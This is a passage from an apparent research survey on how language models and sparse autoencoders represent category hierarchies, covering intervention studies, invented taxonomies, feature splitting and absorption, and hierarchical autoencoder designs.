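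They then tested the same part only on cases where membership and similarity conflict, such as penguins and bees. The score fell from 85 to 67 percent for Gemma 2 9B, and from 80–83 to 63–65 percent for the other three models. A part that carried only similarity would score well below 50 percent on these cases, while the score of one that carried only membership should not drop at all. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled, though judging by the scores, membership still seems to count for more. The drop was only 3 to 5 points with a similarity measure based on text.

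Some of the drop may reflect the models' own mistakes. If a model treats bees as birds, faithfully copying its judgment produces an answer that the test marks wrong. Gemma 2 9B's ordinary answers followed category membership 85 percent of the time, and the other models' answers did so 79 to 80 percent of the time. The scores before the drop were close to these rates.

### Teaching a model an invented taxonomy

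A model may have been trained on many facts about robins and birds, so nobody can say exactly which facts it learned and which it inferred. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing both the things and their properties. They arranged eight made-up names in a tree with three levels of branching and gave names on the same branch the same properties. They then mixed statements such as "bisder chubbles bragely" into the continued training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The models could infer the categories only from the pattern of shared properties.

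One further property appeared with a single name. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether it spread to that name's closest relative in the tree, using the measure

advantage = log P(relative's property | name) − average log P(distant names' properties | name)

The advantage became clearly positive during training. It disappeared when the shared properties were left out, so the spread depends on the categories that those properties imply. Clustering the names' vectors in a middle layer of OLMo 2 1B reconstructed the whole tree after training, but not before. Saxe's linear network similarly extends a canary's new property to the salmon, but these models are full transformers trained to predict text.

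The models could also apply the taxonomy to facts that appeared only in the prompt. After learning the shared properties, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B could extend a new property to other members of a category from a few examples in the prompt. When the prompt implied a different grouping, the models increasingly followed it as the number of examples grew.

These experiments show that categories in the training data cause the inference, but not which internal vectors the model uses to make it, because Sobotka and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors. The experiments also cannot show whether the inference depends on category membership or on similarity, because the closest relatives in this tree share the most properties.

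With the same amount of data, the advantage was smaller in larger models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that categories help them less, and the larger Pythia models did memorise faster. But every batch repeated facts about the same eight names for 5,000 steps, and few facts in ordinary text recur so regularly. The result may not hold for facts that appear only occasionally in training.

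### Red airplanes and broken airplanes

People also know when an inference from a category should stop. Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but airplanes with broken engines are not. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested 199 such pairs of a category and a feature on models from the Pythia and OLMo 3 families. They measured how close the feature came to being the model's first choice for the next word:

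G = log P(feature) − log P(most probable word)

G is 0 if the feature is the most probable word, and negative otherwise. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge: memorised ("airplanes are fast"), generalised (which extends to red airplanes but not to slow ones), and flexible (which responds to relevant context). A model with all three should score *fast* highest after "airplanes with strong engines are", lower after "airplanes are" and "red airplanes are", lower still after "airplanes with broken engines are", and lowest after "slow airplanes are".

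| Expected order of scores for *fast* | How often models showed it |
|---|---|
| Strong engines above plain airplanes | 82% in the smallest Pythia, about 50% in the largest models |
| Plain airplanes at or above red ones, with some tolerance | 71% in the smallest Pythia, up to 96% in larger ones |
| Red airplanes above broken engines | 45–58% |
| Broken engines above slow airplanes | 10–24% |

The steady improvement in the second row may not reflect better generalisation, because a model also passes that comparison if *fast* becomes much less likely after "red airplanes are". Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the plain statement more strongly. The third row is more revealing, because the models barely distinguished a harmless detail from one that should cancel the inference. The figures in the last row are far below the 50 percent that guessing would give, possibly because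 *slow* makes its opposite more likely as the next word, whatever the sentence means.

Mun and colleagues also trained a small model on children's stories that included two invented categories, one of them the fast *pezzdens*. When the added text only repeated a plain statement, such as "pezzdens are fast," the statement scored at or above its irrelevant variants in 90 percent of comparisons, but a strengthening context raised the score in only 3 percent. When the text described conditions that strengthen or weaken the feature, the first figure fell to 35 percent and the second rose to 62 percent. A mixture of all types of text did best overall. This early evidence, from two categories and one small model, suggests that a model can learn a statement about a category without learning when to apply it.

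### Similar hierarchies, different use

*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compares seven language models with versions further trained on images and text. The similarities between concepts in the whitened output layer correlated at 0.95 or higher between the two versions. In most pairs, both versions did about equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is a feline. But when the models had to answer a question about mammals from a written scene that mentioned a dog, the version trained on images did better in six of the seven pairs. The geometry of the output layer therefore does not determine how well a model applies its categories. Qin and colleagues found related differences in how the models represent whole questions, but note that this evidence is only correlational.

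*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such inferences work like a rule. The researchers connected a language model to an image network that had learned from pictures alone, and trained only the connection. The training questions named narrow categories such as *parrot* but never *bird*. The combined system still detected birds in new pictures at above-chance rates, so the knowledge that animals such as parrots are birds must have come from the language model.

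Xu and colleagues then scrambled the labels, so that *cardinal* might go with pictures of hummus and *parrot* with pictures of bandages. Performance fell to chance, whereas a model that applied the rule "cardinals are birds" would have detected a bird in a picture of hummus. Performance held up when they swapped labels only within a category, so that *cardinal* went with pictures of eagles. The inference worked only when the pictures under one parent category looked alike.

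### What an intervention proves

If moving a vector along the direction from *France* to *Germany* changes the model's answer, that direction can control the answer. This does not show that the model normally uses the direction, because the changed vector may be unlike any that ordinary text produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common intervention methods produce such vectors, and built a small network in which such vectors give misleading results.

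The network sorts vectors of four numbers into classes A and B. We can call them birds and fish. The birds are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the fish are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network answers "bird" if any of its three units is active. The third unit computes

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

and is active only if the result is positive. For the four animals the results are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so it is never active, and the network recognises birds with its other two units. Now add the difference between the average bird and the average fish, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first fish. The new vector is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit's result is 0.5. The other two units stay inactive. The answer changes to "bird" as predicted, but only through a unit that no real bird activates.

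Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden routes of this kind in four language models. The routes were inactive on all the test prompts and did not change the models' ordinary answers. In a task of choosing between *he* and *she*, 81 to 100 percent of distributed alignment search's successes went through the planted routes when those routes drove individual units outside their normal range. The method searches for whatever changes the answer, so it can find a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

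Shortcuts appear to be less common in unaltered models. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on units outside their normal range. But their check misses most shortcuts in which each unit stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. It caught at most 2.6 percent of the successes that used planted routes of this kind, compared with 80 to 94 percent for the more visible planted routes.

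Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search. Their control with arbitrary words does not rule out that the interventions worked through a dormant route, one the model does not normally use. Sakata and colleagues derived their directions from the model's own computation, which should make shortcuts less likely. But they chose the layers and the number of directions partly by how often interventions succeeded, and they did not report how unusual the changed vectors were. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting this and testing each intervention in several contexts.

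Changing only the prompt nearly quadrupled Qwen3 14B's success rate for organisms, so the low rate does not mean that the hierarchy has no effect on the model's answers.

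## Why do sparse autoencoders split and absorb categories?

Probes and interventions start from categories that researchers choose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own directions. This makes SAEs appealing for discovering which categories a model has, but their training objective favours gaps in broad categories. An SAE can therefore produce a broken hierarchy even when the model's own hierarchy is intact.

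### The objective

An SAE takes a vector a from one layer of a language model and computes

f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + d

The encoder E and the offset b turn the vector into a list of activations f, one for each latent. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of the decoder D is one latent's direction, so â is a sum of directions weighted by their activations, plus a fixed offset d. There are usually many more latents than numbers in a. Training minimises

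‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on every active latent, with its strength set by λ. The directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. TopK SAEs have no penalty term and keep only the k most active latents for each input.

Researchers expected this objective to produce one latent per concept. Many think that a model encodes concepts as directions, and that these directions overlap slightly, which makes room for more concepts than a vector has numbers. Any one text involves only a few concepts, so the shortest accurate description of a vector should be a list of the concepts present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that this works on simple artificial data. They built vectors of 50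 numbers from four perpendicular directions, one of which occurred in 25 percent of the vectors and the others in 5 percent each. When the directions occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them exactly. But parent and child categories do not occur independently, since every robin is a bird.

### Feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a small one-layer language model. In a small SAE, one latent responded to base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents responded to base64, one mainly to the letters, another mainly to the digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. This is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one.

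Splitting is useful if the finer distinctions are real, but the broad category can disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

The training objective can favour an SAE without a broad latent even when there is room for one. In the geometry that Park and colleagues described, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular refinement. Let p be the vector for *bird*, and let c₁ and c₂ be the refinements for *robin* and *gull*. If every bird in the data is a robin or a gull, its vector is either p + c₁ or p + c₂. An SAE with latents for p, c₁ and c₂ can reconstruct both vectors, but it needs two active latents each time. An SAE with latents for p + c₁ and p + c₂ needs only one, so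 its sparsity penalty is lower even though it has no latent for *bird*.

### How a child absorbs its parent

Now suppose that some texts mention a bird without saying what kind. Their vectors are p, while the vectors for robins are p + c, where p and c are perpendicular and each have length 1. If robins make up 30 percent of the bird inputs, the two possible sets of latents compare as follows.

| Input | Share of bird inputs | Active latents with {p, c} | Active latents with {p, p + c} |
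|---|---|---|---|
| Bird of no stated kind | 70% | p | p |
| Robin | 30% | p and c | p + c |
| Average number active | | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Both sets reconstruct every vector exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The *bird* latent then detects only birds other than robins and is inactive on the remaining 30 percent of its category. Its encoder can do this with the direction p − c, whose dot product is 1 with p and 1 − 1 = 0 with p + c. Chanin and colleagues called this *feature absorption*, because the child's latent absorbs the parent's direction.

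Absorption reduces the penalty less when directions have a fixed length. The vector p + c has length 1.41, so a latent of length 1 needs an activation of 1.41 to reproduce it. The average penalty then falls from 1.3 to 1.12 instead of 1.0. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one latent on each robin, which can then represent something else in the vector.

None of this changes the language model, whose vector for a robin still contains p. A probe along p gives the same reading for robins as for other birds. The SAE's directions also preserve the relation between robins and birds, since p + c contains all of p. The gap appears only in the latents' activations. Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and they could miss the gap because those texts would all be about birds.

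When Chanin and colleagues changed their artificial data so that one rare direction (the child) occurred only together with the common one (the parent), the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Absorption was partial when the parent's strength varied. The parent latent then had an activation of 0.22 on a typical child input, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone, because the latent for p + c fixes the proportions of its two parts and the parent latent makes up any shortfall. In another test, the child occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, and the parent latent still dropped to 0.67 when both were present. Absorption can therefore occur even when categories don't nest perfectly, as human categories often don't.

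### Words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models by having them name the first letter of a word, a task with clear right answers. Words that start with S form a parent category, and the word *short* is one of its children. The prompts gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter on the vectors of Gemma-2-2B and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did.

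One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it did not activate on *short*. A latent that responds to variants of the word *short* activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, zeroing the latent had no significant effect. The latent for *short* therefore carried the first-letter information that the model used.

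To measure how common this is, they first identified the main latents for each letter. There was usually one, but sometimes more, as when upper-case and lower-case L had separate latents. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly and on which all the main latents were silent. For each word, they estimated how much zeroing each active latent would reduce the correct letter's lead, meaning its score minus the average score of the other letters. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the next one. The absorption rate is

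absorbed words / words the probe classified correctly

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, whatever its size or sparsity, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those that allowed fewer to be active at once. This fits the derivation, because a larger SAE can devote more latents to single words, and a tighter limit increases the benefit of using one fewer latent.

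The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the main latents are still weakly active or where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts and doesn't zero out latents. It counts absorption as full when the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40 percent of the probe's reading.

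The gaps in a category's latent occur on members that have their own latents, and an SAE is more likely to learn separate latents for common members. A *bird* latent could therefore fail to activate on typical birds such as robins but activate on rarer ones.

Absorption may also explain some failed interventions. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter Gemma gave for a word by switching off the main latent for the true letter and switching on the one for another letter. The edit worked completely on some words but had no effect on others. It should fail on an absorbed word, because that word's own latent still supplies the original letter.

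### Is the penalty too local?

The usual objective scores each input separately. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C2R* that this causes both splitting and absorption, because nothing makes an SAE use the same latent for birds in every input. They added a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For two latents with similar directions, it treats each latent's activations across the batch as a vector and adds the two vectors' lengths.

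If three of ten bird inputs are robins, then without absorption latent p has an activation of 1 on all ten inputs and latent c has an activation of 1 on the three robins. The batch penalty adds the lengths of the two latents' activation vectors, which gives √10 + √3 = 4.89. With absorption, p is 1 on only the seven other birds and c is 1.41 on the robins, which raises the batch penalty to √7 + √6 = 5.10 but lowers the ordinary penalty from 13 to 11.2. If six of the ten inputs are robins, absorption lowers the batch penalty too, from 5.61 to 5.46.

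The guarantee that Jin and colleagues prove is accordingly conditional. Let α be the fraction of the parent's direction that the child has absorbed, A the sum of the parent's squared activations on inputs without the child, and B the corresponding sum for the child's own component. The batch penalty pushes α down only when

α > 1 / (1 + √(A/B))

This held for 88.1 percent of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked, and absorption was already weak in the rest. The median ratio of A to B was about 82, which puts the threshold at 0.10. Below the threshold, this penalty favours slightly more absorption, so on its own it would leave about a tenth of the parent's direction in the child's latent.

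The full method also multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine between the two latents' directions. This factor is 0 for the pair p and c, and 0.5 for the pair p and p + c, so it directly discourages absorption. Comparing the method with OrtSAE, an earlier method that only discourages similar directions, helps show how much the batch penalty adds. The table gives absorption rates on the first-letter task for Gemma SAEs with 65,536 latents and a limit of about 100 active latents per input.

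| Model and layer | Ordinary SAE (Batch TopK) | OrtSAE | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 10.9% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 14.7% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The new method reduced absorption in every case without making reconstruction noticeably worse. But at layer 12 of Gemma, where the figures are averages over five training runs, OrtSAE reduced absorption almost nine-tenths as much, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. In Llama, OrtSAE reduced it less than half as much. Scoring inputs one at a time is therefore plausibly part of the cause, but the results don't show that it is the root cause. An ordinary SAE had a very low absorption rate in Qwen, which shows that absorption depends on more than the type of objective.

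The evidence on splitting is weaker. At layer 12 of Gemma, the ordinary SAE averaged 1.10 main latents per letter, compared with 1.04 for C2R, and these confidence intervals overlap too. Letters rarely split in these SAEs, so the task is a weak test of whether the method prevents splitting.

### When siblings share one latent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word *absorption* for almost the opposite outcome. In its theory, the children lose their separate latents and share a single direction. *Merging* is a clearer name for this.

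They consider a vector that contains k children of the same parent at once. Each child contributes v + αrᵢ, where v is the shared direction, rᵢ is the child's own perpendicular direction, and α now measures how distinctive the children are. The whole vector is

kv + α(r₁ + … + rₖ)

An SAE with a latent for each child can reconstruct this exactly, at a cost of λ per active latent, or λk in total. An SAE with one latent for v pays λ only once but leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

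λ > α²k/(k − 1)

Suppose a vector contains *apple*, *banana* and *pear*, and α is 0.5. The shared latent then has a lower loss than separate latents when λ is above 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with separate latents and 1.05 with the shared one. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so the children merge. Under the theory, merging is more likely when siblings are similar and when many of them occur together. With only one child present there is no boundary, because a latent for that child always gives a lower loss. The formula therefore can't explain why a *bird* latent doesn't activate on robins, and Zhang and colleagues state that it does not predict the gaps Chanin and colleagues found.

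In artificial data, the predicted boundary was within 15 percent of the observed transition in all 30 settings. But this check computed the loss for each of the two options directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. TopK SAEs trained on such data are a better test, and they switched between the two options close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own directions.

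The results for a real language model, Pythia-160m, are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues specified their main test in advance. They took 50 families from WordNet and measured how often a family's members shared a most active latent. Families with a higher predicted boundary should merge less, so they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between predicted boundary and merging, but found +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, since any one latent is more likely to be the most active for a given member of a small family than for a given member of a large one.

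They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the SAE's directions match the parent with how closely they match the children. They chose a version for each layer using the original families, then tested it unchanged on new ones. The correlations were −0.605 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 for 41 families at layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them. This supports some link between a family's geometry and the SAE's directions. The evidence for the boundary itself is weaker, because the calculation used each family's size instead of the number of children present at once, and the SAEs were TopK models, which have no penalty λ. The controls also did not match families for word frequency.

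Intervening on the model did not distinguish parent directions from child directions either. Adding a family's parent direction at layer 6 raised the model's preference for the parent word by a median of 0.052, and adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount. Random directions had almost no effect.

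## Can sparse autoencoders designed for hierarchy recover one?

An ordinary SAE can learn a *bird* latent that doesn't activate on robins, because leaving them out means one fewer active latent. Since early 2025, researchers have designed SAEs to avoid this problem, called absorption, either by changing the training objective or by building parent and child latents into the SAE. Most of these designs reduce absorption, but it is harder to establish whether their parents and children match the model's own categories. The broadest comparison so far found mostly shallow hierarchies with inconsistent activations.

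### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that sit inside one another like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the language model's vector on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

L = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

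Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Suppose again that a bird of no stated kind has the vector p and a robin has p + c, that 30 percent of birds are robins, and that the smallest dictionary holds only the *bird* latent. The error on a robin is ‖c‖² = 1 if that latent is active and ‖p + c‖² = 2 if absorption has made it inactive. The average error over all birds is therefore 0.3 without absorption and 0.6 with it. The full dictionary reconstructs every bird exactly either way, so the nested loss favours a *bird* latent that is active on robins.

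On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents on average, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. It needed one latent per letter instead of three. However, it explained slightly less of the variance in the model's vectors (70 percent instead of 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train.

However, the nested loss can distort the directions learned for child concepts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) tested several designs on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs merged children with their parents. The nested SAE kept them separate but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other, unlike the true directions.

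A small calculation suggests why. Take three equally common birds with vectors p + c₁, p + c₂ and p + c₃, where the shared part p and the refinements c₁, c₂ and c₃ are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. If one latent has to reconstruct all three birds, its best direction is their average, p + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3, rather than p. The first child's latent must then supply c₁ minus the average refinement, which is (2c₁ − c₂ − c₃)/3. Any two of the three children's corrections have a cosine of −0.5, although the refinements have a cosine of 0.

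*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds that nested training does not guarantee the same latents in another training run or at another sparsity level. A parent latent that appears in only one run is weak evidence that the model has the corresponding category.

### Encoding one latent at a time

Costa and colleagues proposed a different encoder, based on an older method called matching pursuit. It picks the latent that best matches the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, then finds the best match to what remains. The remainder is always perpendicular to the latent just chosen, which suits the perpendicular refinements that Park and colleagues described. On the artificial data, this encoder was the only design that recovered both the levels and the similarities between siblings, as long as siblings were not too similar.

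Absorption can still occur with this procedure. If the dictionary contains a latent for p + c, that latent matches a robin better than p does (1.41 against 1), so the encoder picks it first and has nothing left to reconstruct. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found more absorption and splitting on GPT-2 small with matching pursuit than with an ordinary SAE. Costa and colleagues describe their design as a tool that assumes a particular kind of structure and may suit other kinds poorly.

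### Nested sparsity levels

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nested the number of active latents instead of the dictionary. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions. For each image, their SAE computes reconstructions from the k strongest latents at several values of k, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, up to the size of the dictionary. Training minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors. The latents used at a low k are also used at every higher k, and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the strongest few to capture coarse concepts and the rest to add detail.

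The loss does not require this. A single latent for p + c reconstructs a robin perfectly at every k, while separate latents for p and c leave an error at k = 1. But the design does reduce the pressure to be sparse, because at high values of k a broad latent can stay active beside a narrow one without a penalty. In the version that gives low k more weight, about 17 percent of the 6,144 latents (roughly 1,050) were active on a typical image, whereas ordinary SAEs usually allow a few dozen or a few hundred.

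### Children that need an active parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy into the network. Kiho Park and Victor Veitch, who worked on the geometry of Gemma's output layer, are among the authors. A top-level SAE selects a few broad latents, and each of these has its own small SAE, called an expert:

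â = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼa))

The sum runs over the active top-level latents. The term zⱼdⱼ is the parent's contribution. The matrix Vⱼ reduces the vector to a few dimensions, the expert picks one child in that smaller space, and Uⱼ maps the result back. The autoencoder thus represents a corgi as the *dog* direction plus a correction that is available only when *dog* is active.

Muchane and colleagues trained this design on a billion vectors from Gemma 2-2B, with about 8,000 or 16,000 experts in the versions they illustrate. It reconstructed the vectors better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents, and it showed less feature absorption. It also shared more latents between languages. When they compared the eight strongest latents at the end of an English sentence with those at the end of its French translation, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 differed, compared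 with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE. Their evidence that the hierarchy is meaningful is a set of examples, such as a *marriage* latent with children for engagements and divorces. In another example, *Stanford* is a child of *Bay Area*, to which it is related by location rather than category.

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues also lets a child be active only if its parent is, but it can have more than two levels, and during training it moves unused children to other parents. Cao and colleagues added a nested loss, like that of Bussmann and colleagues, because shared activation alone had produced false families. One latent responded mainly to words for time, such as *today* and *morning*, but was always weakly active on *Republican* and *Democrat*, so a latent for those two words was mistaken for its child. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so most narrower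 latents looked like its children.

They therefore require the parent to help rebuild the child's concept. If t is the direction that a probe learns for that concept, and the two latents have directions d_parent and d_child, the score is

min(t · d_parent, t · d_child)

For a robin, t lies along p + c, so the latents p and c both score 0.71. An unrelated parent perpendicular to both scores 0. On GPT-2 small, more of the Tree SAE's pairs than of the other designs' pairs passed both this test and the activation test. Cao and colleagues report that some of the Tree SAE's pairs still fail and that many of its latents are never active.

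### Latents with several parents

People class a bagel as both *bread* and *breakfast food*, but each node in a tree can have at most one parent. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lets each latent have no parents, one, or several. Its method evaluates possible parents as a set, and accepts the set only if all its members are usually active when the child is, together they match the child's contribution better than smaller or rival sets do, and the child still improves the reconstruction. The resulting graph guides further training, and then the method chooses every parent set again.

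In artificial data with 24 latents, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two, the method recovered every latent's set of parents. The Tree SAE and another design, which both allow only one parent per latent, each found two of the eight single parents and could not recover any of the pairs. In Gemma-2-2B, about 65 percent of latents had no relations. Of the 7,091 latents with a parent, 24 percent had more than one. One latent, which Shen and colleagues chose for its readable vocabulary, responds to appellants in court cases. Its three parents respond to appellate language, to forms of the word *appeal*, and to parties in a lawsuit. The child was active on 484 tokens and all three parents were active together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. This resembles a category defined by a combination of attributes, as in Xiong's lattice, more than a branch of a taxonomy.

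The matching rule fits poorly with the geometry other designs rely on. If the child's latent held only the refinement c, it would be perpendicular to p, and the parent would explain none of it. The rule can therefore accept a parent only when the child's direction still contains some of the parent's content.

The two groups' results also conflict. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a language model judged only 23 percent of the Tree SAE's relations to be meaningful, compared with 69 percent of the single-parent relations that they extracted from an ordinary SAE and 77 percent of those from their own design. Low absorption evidently does not ensure meaningful relations, since the Tree SAE had the lowest absorption rate, although it also used fewer active latents. Cao and colleagues used a different model and test, and each group's design scored best on that group's own measure.

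### Seven requirements

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared only existing designs. They first drew on older research on taxonomies to set requirements for a hierarchy of latents, then chose a measure for each.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each latent stands for an understandable concept | How alike the images that activate it are |
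| Children are more specific than their parent | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are similar | Average similarity between the siblings' typical images |
| A child implies its parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | Share of images activating both on which this holds |
| Parents usually appear in a specific form | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
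| Parent and child strengthen together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest child |

Their hierarchies are looser than "is a kind of". For example, a tennis racket may fall under *tennis* because it is a more specific aspect of the sport. A latent may also have several parents.

Most SAEs do not specify which latents are parents of which others, so Grandien and colleagues built a graph from 500,000 captioned web images. They drew an arrow from a parent latent to a child latent if at least 90 percent of the child's total activation fell on images where the parent was also active. They removed rare latents, very small families, latents with an extreme number of children, and arrows that duplicated a longer path. They then scored the graph on another 500,000 images. The 90 percent rule already requires a child to imply its parent, so a high score on that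 row reflects how the graph was built.

They tested six types of SAE with about 6,144 latents each. Five were an ordinary TopK SAE and the nested-dictionary, nested-sparsity, matching-pursuit and expert designs. The sixth, EWG-SAE, divides its latents into groups with different sparsity penalties. They trained all six on vectors from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. DINOv2 learned from images without captions. Gemma-4 E2B is a small Google model that handles text and images, and its vectors came from the image positions.

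### Mostly two levels

The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. The top level has depth 1.

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Parents | Greatest depth | Latents at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
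| Experts | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |

Matching pursuit produced no graph. After its encoder subtracts one latent, similar latents have little left to match, so parents and children are seldom active together. The ordinary SAE did better than its absorption problems would suggest. About a third of its latents were in the graph, and children were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. But their activations were less orderly, and when a parent was active, usually none of its children were.

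Only nested sparsity produced a graph with many latents below the second level, and its parents and children were active together more often. But specificity rose clearly only from the first level to the second and changed little after that. For about 1,700 latents, more than half of the images that activated either the latent or its closest sibling activated both. Some of the extra depth may therefore come from several latents representing nearly the same concept.

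The expert design of Muchane and colleagues had the opposite problem. Its parents and children were active together, because the network enforces this, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. By chance, the child would be more specific in about half the pairs. The share was lower because the parents were fairly coherent while the children often had no discernible theme. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either.

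This version had only 361 experts, with 32 active on each image, so an average parent covered about 9 percent of images. The original text version had 8,000 to 16,000 experts with 32 active on each token, so an average parent covered 0.2 to 0.4 percent of tokens. A parent that covers 9 percent of images may be too broad to have a coherent set of 16 children. The failure shows that the architecture does not guarantee meaningful families, but the original may still have them.

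### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues describe a soft form of absorption in addition to the ordinary, or "hard", form. In soft absorption, the parent and child latents both stay active, but the parent's activation tends to be weaker when the child's is stronger.

Suppose that an image shows a bird that looks more or less like a robin, with the vector p + sc, where s runs from 0 to 1. An SAE with latents for p and p + c can write this as

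p + sc = (1 − s)p + s(p + c)

The *robin* latent has activation s and the *bird* latent has activation 1 − s. The *bird* latent is therefore at 0.8 for a doubtful robin with s = 0.2, and at 0.2 for a clear one with s = 0.8. At s = 1 it is off, which is hard absorption. The image model's vector contains exactly one p in all these cases, so reading the *bird* latent as the strength of the evidence for a bird would wrongly make the clearest robins seem the least bird-like.

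Every SAE had a positive average correlation between parents and their strongest children, but each also had a substantial number of families with negative correlations, as in the example. The nested designs reduced hard absorption but did not eliminate the soft form.

The two measures of strength need careful interpretation. In the exact theory of Park and colleagues, every member of a category has the same score on the parent's vector, so the parent's activation would not rise with the child's. A perfect SAE would therefore show a correlation near zero, and only a negative correlation points to soft absorption. The theory also allows a refinement to be longer than the parent's vector, so a child's latent could correctly be stronger than its parent's. Grandien and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model can be more confident that an image shows an egg than that a chicken laid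 it. They therefore apply these requirements to averages rather than to single images.

### Angels and billiard tables

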